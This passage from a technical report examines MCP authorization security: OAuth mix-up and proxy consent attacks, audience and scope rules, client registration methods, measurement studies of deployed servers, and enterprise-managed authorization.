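4. SmartHome believes the code came from the cat's server and sends it there to exchange it for a token.
5. The cat's server redeems the code at the guinea pig's server, keeps a copy of the token and passes the token on to SmartHome.

Everything then works normally, so nobody notices. PKCE doesn't help, because SmartHome sends its secret to the cat's server together with the code. A resource indicator doesn't help either, because it restricts the token to the pet server, which is where the attacker wants to use it.

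Billieres reported to Anthropic a version of this attack in which a malicious server supplies false metadata (*MCP OAuth Metadata Bypass*, 2026). By his account, Anthropic confirmed that the attack was viable but closed the report as a duplicate because a public request to make clients check the issuer was already open. In March 2026, *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses* (Lauber, 2026) proposed the fix that the July revision adopted.

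Under this repair, before the client opens the browser, it records the issuer from the metadata of the server it has chosen. The authorization server should include its own issuer in the `iss` parameter when it returns the code. The client must compare the two values exactly before it sends the code anywhere. SmartHome would have recorded `https://auth.cat.com` but received `https://auth.guineapig.com`, so it would have stopped at step 4.

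Lauber considered having clients use a separate return address for each authorization server, which also prevents the attack. She rejected this because MCP's preferred registration method describes a client in one fixed file, which can't list an address for every authorization server the client might use.

Clients must check the issuer, but authorization servers only "should" send it, since many don't yet. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) therefore covers four cases:

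| Chosen server's metadata promises an issuer | Response contains one | What the client does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compares it with the recorded issuer |
| Yes | No | Rejects the response |
| No | Yes | Compares it with the recorded issuer |
| No | No | Continues |

The last row leaves a gap because the chosen server in a mix-up is the attacker's, and its metadata can omit the promise. If the honest server doesn't send its issuer, the client continues and the attack succeeds. Users of an authorization server are therefore protected only once that server sends its issuer, whatever the attacker's metadata contains. The maintainers expect to require this in a later revision. Draft 16 of OAuth 2.1 already does, but the July rules still refer to draft 13.

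The comparison also gives no protection if the client took the expected issuer from unvalidated metadata. Nor does it stop the rogue Spotify server, because the client expects a response from Google and gets one, so the issuers match. The problem is where the client sends the token afterwards, which only a resource indicator or a warning to the user addresses.

A malicious authorization server that handles the whole login itself would also pass the issuer check. One of Lauber's slides shows a server called "Gu1nea P1g" beside the real one. If the user picks the fake server and types her password there, the recorded issuer and the returned issuer match because both are the impostor's.

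### Evidence from deployed servers

WorkOS (2026), which sells login services to developers, describes resource indicators and audience checks as "still widely omitted." But no one appears to have published a figure for how many MCP servers skip the audience check or forward clients' tokens.

The closest large study, *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026), analysed 6,137 MCP servers for caller identity confusion, a flaw in which a server obtains access to a service once and then lets anyone who can reach the server use that access. It found missing, cached or reused authorization in 2,846 servers, or 46.4%. This figure isn't a rate of token passthrough, because the study tested whether servers check who is calling, while an audience check establishes which service a token is for. The finding is still relevant to the two-token design. If the scheduling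 server stores a calendar token and doesn't check each caller, a stranger can read the user's appointments without stealing any token.

Many servers don't use OAuth, so the rules on audience don't apply to them. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 380 of 414 audited servers on the public internet lacked OAuth. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found a larger share using it, about 30% of 7,973 servers. They tested for nine flaws, but not for missing audience checks or token passthrough.

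Two flaws disclosed in 2026 show how audience restrictions fail in practice. The first was in FastMCP, a widely used framework for building MCP servers. According to GCVE (2026), its OAuth proxy did not properly handle the `resource` parameter before version 2.14.2. The proxy issued tokens for a general base address instead of the MCP server that the client had named, so a token for one server could work at another. Reviewers of pull request 284 had predicted this failure. GCVE lists a proof of concept but no known attacks.

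The other flaw was in the MCP Registry, a public directory of MCP servers. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-44428* (2026) explains that developers proved their identity to a registry with a token from GitHub whose audience was always `mcp-registry`. Every registry checked for that same value, so someone who obtained a developer's token at one registry could use it at another to publish under that developer's name. INCIBE rates the severity as low, and version 1.7.6 fixed the flaw.

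## Broad scopes, client registration and company control

An audience check limits a token to one MCP server but doesn't limit what the token can do there. Suppose a document server offers three scopes: `files:read`, `files:write` and `admin`, which lets the holder change who can open each folder. A user asks her AI application to summarise a report, which needs only `files:read`. If the application asked for all three scopes at the start, someone who steals the token can read her documents, overwrite them and give outsiders access, whereas a thief with a `files:read` token can only read them.

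The Model Context Protocol security guidance lists other problems with broad tokens. Cancelling one interrupts everything the application does for the user. Logs don't show which permission a task needed, and some users refuse a request that lists too many permissions.

### Asking for scopes as calls need them

The November 2025 revision set out a way for clients to start with few scopes and request more later. The work behind it is known as SEP-835, after its number among MCP's enhancement proposals. Under the Model Context Protocol rules, the document server would use it as follows:

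1. The client sends a request without a token. The server answers "401 Unauthorized" and names `files:read` in the header.
2. The client requests that scope, the user approves, and the application reads the report.
3. She asks the application to correct a figure. The client calls an editing tool, and the server answers "403 Forbidden" with the error `insufficient_scope` and names `files:write`.
4. The client sends her back to the authorization server to approve a new token, then retries the edit.

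Servers "should" name the scopes in step 1, but they don't have to. If a server names none, the client requests every scope listed under `scopes_supported` in the server's resource metadata. A document server that lists all three scopes there would get the broad token at the first login.

The maintainers defend this fallback by arguing that a general-purpose client can't tell which of an unfamiliar server's scopes it needs, and that the authorization server and the user can decide during approval. They intend `scopes_supported` to contain only the scopes for basic functions, and their guidance lists publishing every scope as a common mistake. The fallback is safe if developers follow that advice, but they could easily take the name to mean that they should list everything. The user is a weak safeguard if the approval page lets her only accept or refuse the whole list.

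The other difficulty is how to handle a client's old scopes when it requests new ones. The November rules advised servers to repeat the scopes a client already had. In *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, Soormally tested an example client from MCP's official TypeScript library with a server that named only the scope each operation needed, as the older OAuth standard on access tokens recommends. He works for WunderGraph, which sells software for connecting AI agents to company data.

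The client obtained `employees:read` and looked up staff records. When it tried to change a record, it requested `employees:write` and dropped `employees:read`. The next lookup failed, so it requested `employees:read` and dropped `employees:write`. This repeated endlessly, with the browser opening for approval each time. Soormally argued that the client should combine the scopes, because the server can specify what each operation needs but only the client has a record of the scopes it has collected.

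The July 2026 revision adopted that division. Servers need to name only the scopes for the current operation, and the client adds them to those it requested before. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts this among several clarifications of established OAuth practice. The rule fixes the loop, but tokens grow with use:

| What the user asks for | Scope the server names | Scopes in the token afterwards |
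|---|---|---|
| Summarise a report | `files:read` | `files:read` |
| Correct a figure | `files:write` | `files:read`, `files:write` |
| Share a folder | `admin` | All three |
| Summarise another report | None | All three |

After the third task, a stolen token is as dangerous as one that had every scope from the start. The Model Context Protocol rules have no step for giving up a scope once the task is done. The gradual method still protects users who never share a folder, and users who share one see the request for `admin` when they have a reason to grant it. The authorization server can also issue fewer scopes than the client requests.

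Developers have had trouble using the method. pcarleton reported in *Server SDK support for scope challenges on tool calls* that MCP's server libraries offered no convenient way to request a scope while a tool was running. A GitHub server, for example, may not know if it needs more permission until it sees whether the user wants a public or a private repository. A reviewer of localden's pull request 284 had noticed in 2025 that a server can refuse with a header only in its first reply to a request, so it must check every permission before it starts to answer.

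### Whether scopes can be fine enough

Even the narrow token in the example gives access to every document the user can read, though she asked about only one report. On 22 April 2025, the reviewer DGuhr asked in the same pull request why the specification used scopes when they were widely known to be coarse. He pointed to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that lets a client describe the access it wants in structured detail instead of with a short label.

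Dick Hardt, who edited OAuth 2.0 and co-edits OAuth 2.1, replied that an approval page can't present fine-grained access in a way users would understand. He bet that fine-grained limits were needed only on what a user may do, not on what a client may do on the user's behalf. DGuhr largely agreed about clients, but would "not bet on it", because an MCP server can contain almost anything.

Hardt's distinction works when an employee isn't allowed to open the payroll folder, because the document server can refuse her whatever scopes her token has. It doesn't help when a thief uses her token to read files she is allowed to open. Narrower permissions would limit what the thief could read, provided the employee could understand the permission request or someone else could decide for her. The maintainers haven't settled the matter, and still list scopes for individual tools or resources, and Rich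 Authorization Requests, as topics for discussion.

### Why unknown clients have to register

An authorization server must identify the client requesting access so it can show the client's name on the approval page and send the authorization code to the right return address. Traditionally, a developer registers an application by hand and receives an identifier, but this isn't practical when users can connect any MCP client to any server.

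The March 2025 rules therefore recommended dynamic client registration. A client sends its name and return addresses to the authorization server and gets an identifier back, without anyone's approval. This is convenient, but the authorization server relies on the client to give its real name.

Companies are reluctant to let unknown clients register with the identity provider that logs in their staff. In his April 2025 post, Parecki argued for confining dynamic registration to the MCP authorization server. MCP clients would register there, while the company's identity provider would handle one known client, the MCP authorization server. An administrator could register that server once by hand, so the identity provider would not need to support dynamic registration.

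#### The consent attack on proxy servers

Putting one known client in front of many unknown ones creates a risk of its own. A proxy server, in MCP's usage, is an MCP server that passes requests to another company's service and uses a single client identifier there for all its users. Model Context Protocol warns of an attack that becomes possible when four conditions hold:

- The proxy uses the same fixed identifier at the outside service for every MCP client.
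- The proxy lets MCP clients register themselves.
- The outside service remembers the user's approval in a browser cookie.
- The proxy doesn't ask the user to approve each MCP client separately.

Suppose a user has already approved the proxy at the outside service. An attacker registers a client with the proxy, gives his own return address, and gets her to open a link that starts a login for that client. The outside service receives the proxy's usual identifier and the cookie, so it skips its approval page. The proxy then sends its own authorization code to the attacker's address. He exchanges the code for a token that lets him use the outside service as her, through the proxy.

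This is a *confused deputy* problem because the proxy has authority from the user and uses it for someone she never approved. The audience check doesn't help, because the attacker's token is valid for the proxy.

To prevent the attack, the proxy must show its own approval page before it sends the user onward. The page must name the MCP client, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the code. The proxy must store the user's decision for that client and require the return address to match the registered one exactly. It must also wait until the user approves before creating the cookie that tracks the login, or an attacker could skip the page. Users therefore see a second approval page, which is needed because unknown clients share the proxy's identity.

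### From registration to a published file

The November 2025 revision made Client ID Metadata Documents the preferred method for clients and servers with no prior relationship. Under this method, which Model Context Protocol developed as SEP-991, the client's developer publishes a small file at a web address such as `https://app.example.com/oauth/client-metadata.json`. That address serves as the client's identifier everywhere. According to Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), an authorization server handles it in four steps:

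1. It receives the address in the client's authorization request and fetches the file.
2. It checks that the identifier inside the file is identical to the file's address.
3. It checks that the return address in the request appears in the file.
4. It shows the user an approval page with the client's name.

An attacker can't edit the file at `app.example.com`, so he can no longer register a well-known application's name with a return address on his own website and pass the client off as genuine. The authorization server doesn't have to keep a record for every installation, and a company can choose to accept files only from domains it trusts. An identifier from dynamic registration, by contrast, works only at the authorization server that issued it, and the July 2026 rules forbid clients from reusing it at another.

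The file proves that its publisher controls a domain, but not that the publisher is honest. A server that accepts files from any domain will also accept an attacker's file, and the user then has to notice the unfamiliar name. Fetching files is also risky because an attacker could submit an address inside the authorization server's private network and make the server send requests there. The Model Context Protocol recommends blocking private network addresses.

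Clients should use a prearranged identifier if they have one, otherwise a metadata document, and dynamic registration only as a fallback. The July 2026 revision deprecated dynamic registration, so new software should not adopt it. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) sets the earliest removal at the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027. The maintainers may keep dynamic registration longer for authorization servers that can't read metadata documents.

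#### The localhost weakness

A desktop application usually receives its authorization code at `localhost`, which means "this computer". The application's metadata document can list that address but can't prove which program is listening there. A malicious program on the user's machine can give the genuine application's metadata document as its identifier and wait for the code on a local port. The user sees the genuine application's name on the approval page.

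The Model Context Protocol rules require authorization servers to display the hostname of the return address, and recommend an extra warning when a client lists only `localhost` addresses. Neither measure distinguishes the two programs, since both use `localhost`, but a warning may still help a user who didn't just start a login. Authorization servers may also demand further proof of the client's identity, though the rules don't require it.

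### What the measurement study found

A team led by researchers at Fudan University examined how servers handle these duties in practice. In their study of May 2026, Zhou and colleagues collected 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines that index internet-connected machines, then sent each one an MCP greeting. They confirmed 7,973 live servers:

| How the server controls access | Servers | Share |
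|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The researchers looked at a random sample of the 3,233 servers in the first row and found that most were tests or demonstrations, so the figure is not a count of servers leaking private data. One server in the sample, however, gave anyone access to more than 5,000 customer records from a company's internal system.

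They then tested 119 OAuth servers for nine kinds of flaw and found at least one in every server, 325 in all. On 114 servers (95.8%), anyone could anonymously register a client with any return address. An attacker who does this can send a user a link to the server's real approval page. If the user approves, the authorization code goes to the attacker, who can exchange it for a token and take over the user's MCP session.

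The figure of 114 partly reflects dynamic registration itself, which exists to accept clients that no one has vetted. But registration doesn't account for all the failures. In 102 servers, the researchers found weak PKCE enforcement, an approval page that didn't show the return address, or both. The return address was missing on 72 servers, most of the sample, so their users lacked basic information they needed to detect a misdirected code.

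Zhou and colleagues could automate their tests only where clients could register themselves, so their sample doesn't represent all OAuth servers. They started with the 1,118 servers that advertised dynamic registration, then removed duplicates, servers they couldn't reach or log in to, and other unsuitable cases, which left 119. Their search also didn't cover servers on private company networks. Their nine flaw types exclude both token passthrough and excessive scopes.

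The researchers recommend restricting return addresses, enforcing PKCE and moving to metadata documents. The first two measures would help servers that keep dynamic registration during the transition. Metadata documents would stop an attacker from claiming another company's domain, but an open server would still depend on its approval page.

### Who grants access in a company

Every arrangement so far ends with a user deciding whether to approve a client. *MCP Authorization is a Non-Starter for Enterprise* argues that users don't grant access to a company's internal systems, because the company already logs its staff in through single sign-on and knows who they are. The company only has to enforce its policy on who can use which system. Companies also want to know exactly which programs are connecting, and they don't allow anonymous registration. Solo.io, the vendor behind the post, sells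 gateway software.

The post's alternative builds on a company's existing login. The MCP server receives a token that identifies the employee, and the AI agent has its own verifiable identity. Central policies then use both identities to decide what to allow. For example, a policy could let a tax agent call a tax calculator but block a reservations agent, regardless of which employee was using the agent. The post assigns much of this work to a gateway and recommends the open-source agentgateway.

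A company can reasonably set these rules for its own systems, and it can change a central policy without editing each MCP server. The post is less convincing when it dismisses the authorization code flow as unused inside companies, since single sign-on through OpenID Connect commonly uses that flow. The gateway should also exchange the employee's token for one meant for the specific MCP server, or the audience problem returns.

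Hardt proposed a different change in SEP-1299. According to *MCP Authorization is a Non-Starter for Enterprise*, he considered MCP's reliance on unvetted, self-registering clients a novel use of OAuth. He wanted the client to sign its requests with a key so the server could tell that the same client was still calling. When the server needed a user to log in or approve something, it would ask the client to arrange an interaction, and the server would handle all the OAuth and single sign-on steps itself.

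The proposal would keep clients simple and remove the need to register them with an authorization server. However, a signature shows only that the caller holds the same key as before, not that a reputable company made the client. Server developers would also have to take back much of the login work that the June 2025 redesign had let them delegate. The July 2026 revision still treats the MCP client as an OAuth client.

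#### Parecki's answer: approval by an administrator

Parecki kept OAuth but moved the decision. His proposal, SEP-990, lets a company's administrators control through the identity provider which MCP servers their staff can use. Employees no longer have to connect and approve each service themselves. Model Context Protocol lists the proposal as final, and the resulting extension is called Enterprise-Managed Authorization. With a project-tracking service as the example, it works like this:

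1. An administrator allows the AI application to use the project tracker's MCP server.
2. An employee logs in to the application through the company's identity provider.
3. The application asks the identity provider for access to the project tracker. If company policy allows it, the identity provider issues a signed statement about the employee, called an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant.
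4. The application presents this statement to the MCP server's authorization server, which returns an access token.

The employee sees no approval page for the project tracker. The MCP server's own authorization server still issues the token, so the extension avoids using tokens straight from a company login, which Parecki had objected to earlier. It also partly addresses peteski22's complaint that company networks may block staff from reaching outside approval pages. If the MCP server needs data from another service, it still has to get a separate token from that service.

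The extension requires less of a company that uses outside services than Solo.io's plan does, because each service keeps its own authorization server and only has to trust the company's identity provider. Solo.io's policies can take more circumstances into account on each call, such as the time of day or the device. The two can work together, with administrators approving connections through the extension and a gateway checking individual calls. Central approval also makes mistakes more serious, because an administrator who allows a harmful server exposes every employee the policy covers.

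Carleton (2026) announced in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* on 18 June that the extension was stable. Anthropic had added it to Claude, Claude Code and Cowork, and Microsoft had added it to its Visual Studio Code editor. According to Model Context Protocol, seven services supported the extension at launch: Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase. Okta at first restricted its Claude integration to approved beta participants. WorkOS later reported that the feature was generally available in Claude, with Datadog, Notion and Slack added.

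InfoQ (2026) took the range of early adopters as a sign that the project wants central control to feel like a default, not a special integration. But ten named services are few compared with the 2,428 OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues found. Okta was the only identity provider supported at launch, so companies whose staff log in through another provider had to wait. The Model Context Protocol project's open topics still include gaps in identity providers' capabilities and the difficulty of connecting MCP servers to products such as Entra ID, Ping and Keycloak.
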